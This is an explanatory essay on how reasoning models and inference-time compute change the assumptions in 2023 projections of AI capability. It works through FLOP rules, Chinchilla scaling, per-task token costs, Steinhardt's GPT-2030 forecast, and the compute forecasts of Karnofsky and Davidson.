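# How reasoning models and inference-time compute changed the assumptions behind 2023 projections of AI capability

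## How computing is divided between training a model and using it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece, and repeats the calculation on the longer passage. Its developer pays for computing at two points. Training takes weeks or months and sets the numbers that make up the model. After that, every answer requires more computing, known as inference compute or test-time compute.

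In 2023 a forecaster could estimate how much computing a developer would be able to afford for training in some future year, and from that alone work out how capable the model would be, how fast it would run and how many copies could run at once. A June 2023 forecast of the models of 2030 did this. From September 2024, developers released models that write at length before they answer and that, up to a point, answer better the more they write. Capability now also depends on the computing used for each answer, so part of the 2023 reasoning has to be replaced.

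### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about 75 English words per 100 tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. The model produces each token with a forward pass, which is a single run of calculations through the parameters from input to output. Computing work is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

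Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give two rules of thumb for estimating FLOP from a model's parameter count. In a forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass because it has to calculate the effect of changes in each layer's inputs as well as in its parameters. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or about 6ND for a model trained on D tokens.

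Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 205 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10 billion × 205 billion, or 1.23 × 10²² FLOP. Each token it then produces takes 2 × 10 billion, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹³. The training run therefore used as much computing as 615 million such answers. In general, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, and producing one token takes 2N. Dividing the first by the second gives 3D, so the computing used to train a model of any size could produce about three times as many tokens as its training text contained.

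Both rules are approximations. Kaplan and colleagues left out most of the computation for attention, the part of the calculation in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This made little difference for their models, which handled about a thousand tokens at a time. But the omitted computation per token grows with the length of the text. For a typical 70-billion-parameter design of 2022, by their formula, it equals the 2N term at roughly 100,000 tokens. A model working through a very long task can therefore need much more computation per token than 2N, unless its designers have made attention more efficient.

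Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction. They use only some of their parameters on any given token, so N has to count only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has about 670 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ in its dataset *training tokens per parameter*.

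### Why the training budget used to fix the cost of a token

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers usually measure success by the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. For a fixed budget of C FLOP, C ≈ 6ND fixes only the product of the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D. A developer must therefore choose between a larger model and more training text, since doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the budget allows.

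Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase in computing into model size. They estimated that, for a computing budget C, the best number of parameters grows as C to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as C to the power 0.27. Developers followed this advice and built models with hundreds of billions of parameters, most of them trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, re-examined the question by training over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. For each budget, they found a best size, and both smaller and larger models had a higher loss. They used three methods to estimate how the best size and amount of data change with the budget, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for parameters and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for data. Both therefore grow roughly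 as the square root of the budget. A hundred times the computing calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text, and the ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier team's error mainly to the learning rate schedule, the plan by which adjustments to the parameters shrink as training goes on. The earlier team had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of its length, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

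They then tested their recommendation by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same computing budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Others have since reproduced the main result, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, though one group found that better text lowers the ideal number of tokens per parameter.

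The Chinchilla law links the compute a model uses per token to its training budget. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters has a training budget C of 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. N is therefore the square root of C/120, and running the model takes 2N FLOP per token. The table's budgets, model sizes and amounts of data come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and its figures for compute per token are calculated as 2N.

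| Training budget (FLOP) | Best size (parameters) | Training tokens | FLOP per token produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 1.23 × 10²² | 10 billion | 205 billion | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 2 × 10¹² |
| 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 2 × 10¹³ |

From top to bottom, training compute grows about a hundred million times and compute per token grows ten thousand times. Epoch AI estimates more roughly, without using a ratio, that one forward pass takes about the square root of the FLOP used in training. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 used 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per forward pass and 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training.

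This only works if developers train in the Chinchilla way, and they have largely stopped doing so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. It ignores the computing needed to run the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) included that in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They fixed the quality of the model and minimised total computing, counted as 6N per training token plus 2N per token of later use. If a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects users to put 10 trillion tokens through it, the option that uses the least computing is to train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28% of the total.

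Meta trained the 70 billion parameters of Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, far above the Chinchilla ratio of 20. By the 6ND rule, training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute would have trained a model of about 230 billion parameters, which would have needed more than three times as much compute to produce each token. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that by August 2025, recent models whose parameters anyone can download had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of data to active parameters. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that model size as a fraction of the Chinchilla optimum falls by about 42% each year.

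Heavy use of computing per answer also favors training a smaller model on more data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who knows in advance how much computing each question will get should do this and let the model make more attempts. A projection that assumes Chinchilla training will therefore tend to overestimate the cost of a token.

### What happens after pretraining

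Post-training is further training that makes a pretrained model useful for particular purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it needs a moderate amount of computing and a lot of human labour, although computer-generated text is reducing the labour needed.

Reinforcement learning is one method of post-training. The model produces outputs, the training process rewards some and penalises others, and the parameters shift to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may reflect people's preferences, or, in mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of the answer. Training with such automatic checks is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

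A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Each token takes another forward pass, so a longer chain uses more computing on the same question with the same parameters. A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought that improve its answers.

Distillation means training one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger or more expensive one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, it spreads existing capabilities more readily than it creates new ones.

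A model's time horizon measures its capability by the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. The same survey includes an estimate that the time horizon for software tasks doubles about every seven months.

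### Cost per token, tokens per task and cost per task

Compute per token is about 2N FLOP, where N is the model's parameter count, and cost per token is the provider's list price. Multiplying either by tokens per task, the number of tokens a model goes through to finish a piece of work, gives the compute per task or the cost per task, which is what the customer pays. When models wrote little beyond the visible answer, the price of a token was a fair guide to the price of the work, but with reasoning models it can mislead. By the 2N rule, a model with 10 billion parameters that writes 30,000 tokens to solve a problem uses 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is three times the 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP used by a model with 100 billion parameters that solves it in 1,000 tokens, even though each of the smaller model's tokens takes a tenth of the compute.

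*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models in pairs on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, in one case 28 times as much. In the revised version, which has 336 comparisons, the share is roughly one in three.

Most of the cost of using a reasoning model comes from reasoning tokens, which the customer may never see. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that these tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost across its runs of reasoning models. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens but bills them as output.

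The cost of using a model can vary widely between attempts, even at a fixed price per token. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of the 30 problems from a 2026 American mathematics contest. At the default setting, the median attempt cost 4 cents and the most expensive cost 53 cents. The instructions and prices were the same throughout, so nearly all of that spread comes from the number of tokens the model wrote. Because failed attempts also cost money, Moon also divides the total cost by the number of correct answers. Each correct answer cost 7.7 cents with Sonnet 5, 2.5 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 21.6 cents with Claude Fable 5, the only one of the three to solve every problem.

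Developers now sell models that differ in how many tokens they use. The software developer Simon Willison was puzzled that Google charged the same price per token for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon; Google explained that Argon uses fewer tokens per turn. The *AI Trends* page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, plots the cost of a benchmark task separately from the price of output tokens.

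A count of tokens is also misleading for agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools. At each step an agent rereads the record of its earlier steps, and the provider charges much less for this repeated text because it can reuse the earlier calculations. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of a set of programming tasks at Kimi K3's list prices. With the model set to reason briefly, repeated input made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the cost, while the text the model wrote made up 3.6% of the tokens and more than half of the cost.

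## June 2023: a forecast of 2030 models and the arithmetic behind it

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published *What will GPT-2030 look like?* in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The forecast (Steinhardt, 2023) described a hypothetical large model of 2030, which he called GPT2030. He expected it to work at five times human speed, and he expected the computing power used to train it to be enough for 1.8 million years of work at a human pace.

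GPT-4 had surprised many people, and an earlier model's skill at mathematics had surprised Steinhardt. He blamed these surprises on a habit of looking at the best current system and adding whatever improvements felt reasonable. He proposed instead to measure how fast each quantity had been growing, extend the trend, and then look for reasons growth might speed up or slow down. His ranges run from his 25th to his 75th percentile estimates, and he warned that they were probably too narrow.

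### Speed: people, GPT-4 and GPT2030

Steinhardt needed a rate for human thought to compare a model with a person. Published estimates put reading at about 300 words a minute, speech at 160 and listening at around 400. People think in flashes of words rather than whole sentences, so he found two figures for thinking, about 380 words a minute if only the flashes are counted and about 4,200 if each is written out as a full sentence. He chose 380, which is close to the reading and listening rates. At four tokens to three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute. A year of thinking at that rate, day and night, comes to 263 million tokens, the figure used for a work-year in the rest of this section.

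If a person thought at 4,200 words a minute, 11 times the assumed rate, every estimate in work-years would be 11 times smaller. Steinhardt also suspected that the ratio of tokens to words was too low, and that 3:2 or even 2:1 would be more realistic.

His measurements of the models' speed came from early April 2023. His collaborator Lev McKinney asked each model to count upwards from 1, stopped it after a set number of tokens between 100 and 1,900, and fitted a line to the times. The slope gives the time per token, excluding the delay before a reply begins. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 1,641. In a family of open models called Pythia, making a model k times larger slowed it by a factor of about k^0.6.

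Future models would be larger, which slows them down, but they would run on better chips with better software. Steinhardt wrote that after more than ten hours with the data he was mostly just very uncertain which effect would be larger. His median was five times human speed, or about 42 tokens a second, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. He chose five because he thought the practical benefits of more speed would diminish beyond roughly that point.

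That reasoning made sense for a product whose output people read as it appeared. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* notes that developers once considered 10 tokens a second, about human reading speed, good enough. Models that reason at length have made that standard obsolete, because the user must now wait for the end of a long text that may go unread.

### The k-squared rule

A developer can also make each copy of a model run faster by accepting lower throughput, meaning the total number of tokens that a given set of chips produces. Steinhardt had shown in an earlier essay, *How Fast Can We Perform a Forward Pass?* (2022), that if the developer accepts a k-fold cut in throughput, each copy can run k² times faster. The forecast's figure of a model working at 125 times human speed comes from this rule.

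A forward pass consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, done one after another. Engineers can split each matrix into m × m blocks and give each block to a separate GPU. Each GPU processes a batch of b requests together. For each multiplication, it performs 2m²b FLOP, moves 4mb + 2m² bytes in and out of its memory, and exchanges 4mb bytes with other GPUs. These three operations overlap, so the slowest one determines how long the multiplication takes.

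Suppose the engineers now reduce both m and b by a factor of k. The arithmetic falls by a factor of k³, because it scales with m²b, but the memory and network traffic falls only by a factor of k². If the three jobs took equal time before, traffic is now the bottleneck, and the multiplication takes 1/k² as long as it did. The arithmetic units are busy for only 1/k of that time, which accounts for the lost throughput.

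With k = 5, chips that had been running 125 copies at five times human speed would run a single copy at 125 times human speed. That copy would write about 1,040 tokens a second, but the chips' total output would fall from the equivalent of 625 people to 125.

Steinhardt said that his derivation ignored latency, the fixed delay whenever GPUs exchange results, however short the message. He noted that latency would eventually become the limit, but in the 2023 forecast he thought the rule would hold for speed-ups of at least 100 times. He also cautioned that newer GPUs need to do more arithmetic per byte to be fully used, which leaves less room for cutting matrices into small blocks.

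*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) restores latency to the calculation. In a typical design, each layer of the model needs four exchanges between GPUs, one after another. Each exchange takes longer as more GPUs take part, and in Erdil's simple version the delay grows roughly as the square root of their number. Adding GPUs therefore reduces the time spent on arithmetic and memory reads but increases the time spent on communication. Past some number of GPUs, adding more makes the model slower, however much the customer is willing to pay.

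For GPT-4's reported design running on Nvidia's H100 chips, the simple version gives a top speed of 56 tokens a second on 173 GPUs. Erdil's fuller version gives 106 tokens a second on 460 GPUs with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. These speeds are about 7 and 13 times the human rate. So on those chips, a model like GPT-4 could exceed the forecast's median of five times the human rate but could not reach 125 times.

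Latency also matters well before the k-squared rule is taken to extremes. Steinhardt's essay estimated that a forward pass of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla would take about 0.7 milliseconds on A100 chips, or about 1,400 tokens a second, without reducing throughput. Erdil's model gives a ceiling of 132 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, which is the same size, on the same type of chip. The k-squared rule is correct about bandwidth and arithmetic, but these are often not the bottleneck on real clusters.

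### The training overhang

To estimate how much work the models of 2030 could do, Steinhardt used what he called the training overhang, the amount of work a model could do if the computing power that trained it were used to run it. He started from GPT-3 and scaled up.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens GPT-3 could produce for its training budget | 3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹¹ tokens |
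| The same in work-years | ÷ 263 million | about 3,400 |
| Growth in training compute by 2030 | 10²⁸ ÷ 3.1 × 10²³ | about 33,000 times |
| Growth in the overhang | square root of 33,000 | about 180 times |
| Work-years in 2030, before corrections | 3,400 × 180 | about 620,000 |
| Correction for GPT-3's size | × 4 | about 2.5 million |
| With growth of 100 times, to allow for limited data | 3,400 × 100 × 4 | about 1.4 million |
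| Steinhardt's published figure | his judgement | 1.8 million |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. The shortcut of tripling the training text gives about 900 billion, or 9 × 10¹¹, which matches the starting point.

He chose a figure for 2030 training compute that lay between two forecasts. Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated from more than 500 existing models to a central figure of 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10³⁰. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected 2.3 × 10²⁷. The geometric mean of the two central figures is about 10²⁸.

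Under the Chinchilla law, a model's compute per token grows as the square root of its training compute, so the number of tokens that the training compute could generate does too. A model trained with 33,000 times as much compute needs about 180 times as much compute per token and has about 180 times the overhang.

GPT-3 was a poor baseline, however, because OpenAI had built it before the Chinchilla result. Steinhardt estimated that the best model for the same training compute would have been a quarter of the size. Each of its tokens would have needed a quarter as much compute, so its overhang would have been four times larger, and he applied that factor to his 2030 forecast. A direct calculation gives a similar result. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁸ FLOP trains a model of about 9 trillion parameters on 183 trillion tokens, and three times that many tokens is 2.1 million work-years. His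 figure of 2.5 million is slightly higher because he rounded the correction for GPT-3 up to four.

He then considered a possible shortage of text, citing a study that projected high-quality text would run out by 2026. The study implied that datasets would grow only eightfold by 2030, in which case the overhang would also grow eightfold instead of 180-fold. He thought this was too pessimistic because he expected developers to find ways to use lower-quality or model-generated text.

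Training on synthetic text would have the opposite effect. Steinhardt's example was a method in which a model writes 32 chains of thought for each problem and then trains on some of them. If five of the 32 are good enough to use, each usable one takes 6.4 forward passes to generate, plus the equivalent of two more for the backward pass. The total is 8.4, compared with 3 for ordinary training text. Training then takes 2.8 times as much compute per token while running the model takes the same amount, so by the square-root rule the overhang rises by a further factor of 1.7, to about 300-fold growth. Steinhardt made this side calculation to bound an estimate, but developers would soon spend part of their training budgets in much this way.

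Weighing these possibilities, he guessed that the overhang would grow between 12-fold and 200-fold, with a central estimate of 100-fold, and gave the result as 1.8 million work-years. His stated factors multiply to about 1.4 million, and reaching 1.8 million would take growth of about 130-fold. The published number and its range of 0.4 to 10 million are best read as judgements made near the end of a calculation. Before considering data, he had a range of 0.8 to 9 million, which reflected uncertainty about the training budget alone, and he widened it intuitively. The difference between 1.4 and 1.8 million is small compared with the final range, which spans a factor of 25.

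For comparison, Steinhardt guessed that GPT-4's overhang was already 130,000 work-years. GPT2030 would have about 14 times as much.

### From work-years to copies

After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run copies of it. Steinhardt assumed that the training run would last no more than 1.2 years. Chips that could do 1.8 million work-years of thinking in that time could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. He considered this estimate conservative because the company could buy or rent more computing power once it had a model worth running, perhaps enough for ten times as many copies.

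A work-year here is 8,760 hours, while a person with a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year. The 1.8 million work-years are therefore equivalent to nearly 8 million years of full-time employment.

According to the forecast's summary, GPT2030 could do all this work in 2.4 months because its copies run at five times human speed. That does not follow from the overhang alone. Running each copy five times as fast uses up computing five times as fast, so the same chips can run only a fifth as many copies. If training took 1.2 years, spending the same amount of computing on the same chips also takes 1.2 years, however fast each copy runs. Finishing in 2.4 months would require either a training run that short or about six times as many chips.

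Steinhardt made a related mistake in the fastest case. He first wrote that at 125 times human speed, the company could simulate a year of work by each of 360,000 people in three days. Tom Davidson, a researcher who had been building his own forecasting model, objected that this required more computing than the chips could supply, and Steinhardt accepted the correction. Chips that can run 1.5 million copies at human speed could run 300,000 copies at five times human speed or, if the k-squared rule held, 2,400 copies at 125 times.

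Neither point weakens the forecast much, since 300,000 copies working without breaks at five times human speed would still amount to a very large organisation. But both show that speed and the number of copies depend on the same compute, so a projection that raises one must lower the other or add chips.

The number of copies also determined how fast Steinhardt expected the model to learn. All copies have the same parameters, so developers can combine what each one learns and share it with the rest. He estimated that a million copies learning at human speed would gain 2,500 years of experience a day. He checked the figure of a million copies against demand as well as supply. In January 2023, about 13 million people used ChatGPT each day, and he estimated that they took in about 50,000 person-days of text. A service with 20 times as many users would reach a million person-days.

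### What the copies would be good at

Steinhardt described GPT2030 as a "sped-up worker" with a different mix of skills from a human's, failing at some things people find easy and excelling at some they find hard. He expected it to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, and possibly at protein engineering. Some of his predictions were precise enough to score. For example, he gave even odds that the model would prove more of five randomly chosen theorems from a combinatorics journal than the median member of a university mathematics department, and would do so faster than most members. A later section compares his dates with what happened.

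He named three obstacles to using all this labour: the models' uneven skills, the time and money that physical experiments take however fast a model runs, and the models' limited autonomy. Models of the time could write only a few thousand tokens of a chain of thought before they got "stuck" and stopped producing anything useful. He guessed that by 2030 they would manage several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect them. At 500 tokens a minute, one eight-hour day is 240,000 tokens, so he was forecasting roughly a hundredfold increase in how long a model could work usefully.

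Given these obstacles, he concluded that the model would matter most in tasks that suit its skills, need only data it can collect quickly, and either break down into reliable steps or allow success to be checked automatically. Mathematics meets all three conditions, as do large parts of machine-learning research and the search for security flaws. He expected the model to outcompete most professional mathematicians, and to run and write up machine-learning experiments while people decided what was worth trying.

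Steinhardt anticipated much of what was coming. He expected models to get much better at long chains of thought and to do best where answers can be checked. But he treated the length of a chain of thought as a limit on how much a model could do without supervision, and his arithmetic has no term for how much a model's answer to the same question improves when it thinks for longer.

### Other projections of the period

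Other forecasters had made the same kind of calculation with different inputs. A 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used biological reference points such as the human brain to estimate the computing needed to train a transformative AI system. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky drew on it in 2022 for *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumed that a system arriving around 2036 would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run at a human level. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work, so whoever trained the system could run several hundred million copies for a year.

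Steinhardt thought estimates of this kind were somewhat high. His own method gives about 18 million work-years for a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP. The results differ because the two methods assume different amounts of compute to run the model. In Steinhardt's method, more training compute means a larger model that takes more compute to run, so a system trained with 10³⁰ FLOP would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to think at human speed. Karnofsky based his running compute on the biological estimates, using a tenth of Cotra's central figure, and did not increase it with training compute in the way the Chinchilla law requires.

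Davidson (2023) published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* the same month as Steinhardt's forecast. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His model measured progress in effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a better algorithm counts the same as more chips. His best guess was that automating every task would take 10³⁶ FLOP of training with 2020 algorithms, and that automating 20% would take a ten-thousandth of that. He simulated how quickly investment, better hardware and better software would close the gap, including the help that AI itself would give to research. Over many runs with varied assumptions, the median time from 20% to full automation was about three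 years.

| Projection | Training (FLOP) | Running one copy at human speed (FLOP per second) | Years of work for the training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ (implied) | 1.8 million |
| Karnofsky | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 300 million |
| Davidson | 10³⁶ (2020 algorithms) | 10¹⁶ (2020 algorithms) | about 3 trillion (by division) |

Davidson went further than the others in considering the computing available to run models. By his numbers, the world would have enough to run about 10 trillion human-level systems by the time anyone could train one. He thought it implausible that all this computing would sit unused before then. Existing results suggested that a model could make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. In one OpenAI result, writing 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

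Davidson therefore assumed that developers could make up for less training compute by using more compute to run the model. In his example, a developer trains a model with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement, and then runs it with enough compute for 100 billion copies of a model trained with the full amount. The weaker model does the work of only 1 billion of those copies, so the developer needs 100 times as much running compute for the same output. Davidson thought such trades could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of between 10 and 1,000, possibly more. Including them brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

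A prominent forecast in June 2023 included the idea that compute used to run an AI model can replace compute used to train it. Davidson treated this as an adjustment to a forecasting model whose main driver was still the largest training run. He ranked the amount of training compute that could be replaced last among the seven inputs that mattered most to the speed of the transition. He also listed as a limitation that his forecasting model did not separately represent data or training environments, the simulated tasks in which an AI model practises.

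When Davidson wrote his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, an A100 chip supplying about 10¹⁴ FLOP a second rented for about a dollar an hour. A common estimate of the brain's computing is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so matching a brain would cost about $10 an hour, and that cost was falling. Davidson therefore expected that once AI could do a task, it would do it more cheaply than a person. In a footnote, he acknowledged that the first system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, in which case the date that mattered would be when automation became profitable.

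Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used another method in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023. Human text is partly unpredictable, so a model's loss has a floor above zero. The gap between the loss and that floor measures how much the model's writing differs, token by token, from a person's. As the gap shrinks, an ideal judge needs a longer passage to tell the two apart. Scaling laws relate the gap to training compute, which makes it possible to estimate how much training a model would need to imitate a person over a text as long as a scientific paper. Barnett and Besiroglu treated this estimate as an upper bound on the training needed to do a scientist's work, since a model might do that work without being able to pass for a scientist. In their framework, longer and harder work requires a larger training run.

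### Five assumptions

Steinhardt's arithmetic and his conclusions about its effects depend on five assumptions, which he did not list. The other forecasts share some of them.

1. Capability follows training compute. Once training is over, a model can do more work by running longer or in more copies, but it does not become able to solve harder problems. Davidson's adjustment is the main exception in the forecasts of 2023.

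2. One token from a model does the work of one token of human thought. Steinhardt knew this was rough, and could see errors in both directions. Models write finished code and referenced arguments, which take people much longer than thinking the same number of words. They are also verbose, so each of their words does less. He thought developers could train some of the verbosity away, but doubted that models would match the economy of people's thinking in flashes. The conversion from tokens to work-years has no other basis.

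3. The cost of a token follows from training compute, by way of the Chinchilla law. Steinhardt corrected for GPT-3's departure from the law and considered how a shortage of data might cause others. He did not consider that developers might deliberately train much smaller models in order to make them cheap to run.

4. The training hardware sets the number of copies. For Steinhardt this was a minimum, which a company could exceed by buying more chips. The argument is still in use: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he expects the resources that train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It gives the number of copies that can think at a certain rate, and says nothing about how much thinking each task will take.

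5. Skill is uneven, and strongest where work can be checked. Steinhardt reached this by looking at which tasks would suit a fast, tireless and somewhat unreliable worker. An automatic check was useful to him mainly because it could keep such a worker on course once it was deployed. He gave it no special role in training.

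## 2021 to mid-2024: early evidence that computing at use could replace training

When Steinhardt made his forecast, there was already evidence against the assumption that capability follows training compute alone. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game won by the first player to connect their two sides of a diamond-shaped grid with tokens. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The network judges positions and suggests moves, and a tree search explores what might follow before the program chooses one.

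Jones could set the size of that search separately for training and for play. Every program searched 64 positions per move during training, then anywhere from 1 to 512 when playing on a nine-by-nine board. More search during play made the programs stronger and could make up for less training. A program trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 15 times as much compute at play to reach the same strength.

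Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper gave the 2N and 6N rules, had suggested the experiment. The result surprised Jones, who had thought compute during play was much "cheaper" than compute in training and had not expected one to replace the other so easily. On reflection, he thought the difference was that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. The gains from search were also regular enough that *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to part of Jones's search data and accurately predicted the rest.

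Hex is a favourable case, because the rules settle who has won. Language models do many tasks for which nothing comparable exists.

### Exchange rates beyond board games

In July 2023, a month after Steinhardt's forecast, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI published *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. They examined five techniques, mostly using other researchers' data, to see how far training and inference compute could substitute for each other without changing performance.

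**Model size against data.** A developer can train a smaller model on more text. Writing I for the compute per token (2N) and T for the training compute (6ND), Villalobos and Atkinson restated the Chinchilla law for the loss L as

L = E + A(I/2)^−a + B(T/3I)^−b

where the other letters are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated. Fixing L gives every combination of training and running compute that produces a model of that quality. By this formula, a developer could cut the compute per token about fivefold by spending about 16 times as much on training.

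To prune a trained model, engineers delete the parameters closest to zero, retrain the rest and repeat. Deleting a fifth of the remaining parameters in each round until a tenth are left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute and reduces the compute needed to run the model to about a tenth. The evidence for this came from image models.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's work on tree search in Hex, and found that the amount of search needed to replace training depends on how good the player already is. Weak players needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold reduction in training. Strong players needed 13 times as much to make up for a 40-fold reduction, and at perfect play the trade-off disappeared.

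In repeated sampling, a model attempts a problem many times and keeps the best result. The data on this method came from AlphaCode, a 2022 system that solves programming-contest problems. When AlphaCode could test every attempt, a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. With only ten submissions allowed, inference compute could replace at most a tenfold increase in training compute, which took about 28 times as much inference compute.

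Villalobos and Atkinson could not quantify the benefit of chain of thought because they found little data on how it grew with more compute, and most versions of the technique could only be turned on or off. Chain of thought later became the main way to use compute on an answer, after OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason at length.

From these cases, they estimated what a developer could do with a model like GPT-4:

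| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no particular facts or very specific skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need reasoning in sequence, or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check, where many attempts can run in parallel | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

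They had seen the last of these only in programming and in formal mathematics, where a computer can check each proof. Even there they had low confidence, because they had extended their curve over twice the range of the data and because the gains from more attempts eventually stopped on an easier set of mathematics problems. Exchange rates of this kind later entered debates about regulation, for example in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.

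### Cheap models for the public, expensive ones in-house

Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to trade compute between training and use in both directions. If 300 million people each sent a model one 1,000-token query a day, it would process about 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model of GPT-3's size by the Chinchilla method takes 3.5 trillion tokens at three times the compute per token, which is about a tenth of the compute needed for a year of queries. Longer training can therefore save compute overall if it reduces the compute needed for each answer.

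They therefore predicted that companies would sell versions of their models that use little compute per answer. These companies could also run much more capable versions for their own staff or a few customers, perhaps to speed up their own AI research. On some tasks, using more compute per answer might give GPT-4 the performance of a model trained with 100 times as much compute, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Safety researchers could use the same method to preview capabilities that would later become cheap enough for everyone.

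Companies did make their standard models cheaper to run. But Villalobos and Atkinson had not foreseen that companies would also sell the expensive way of running them and charge customers for the extra tokens.

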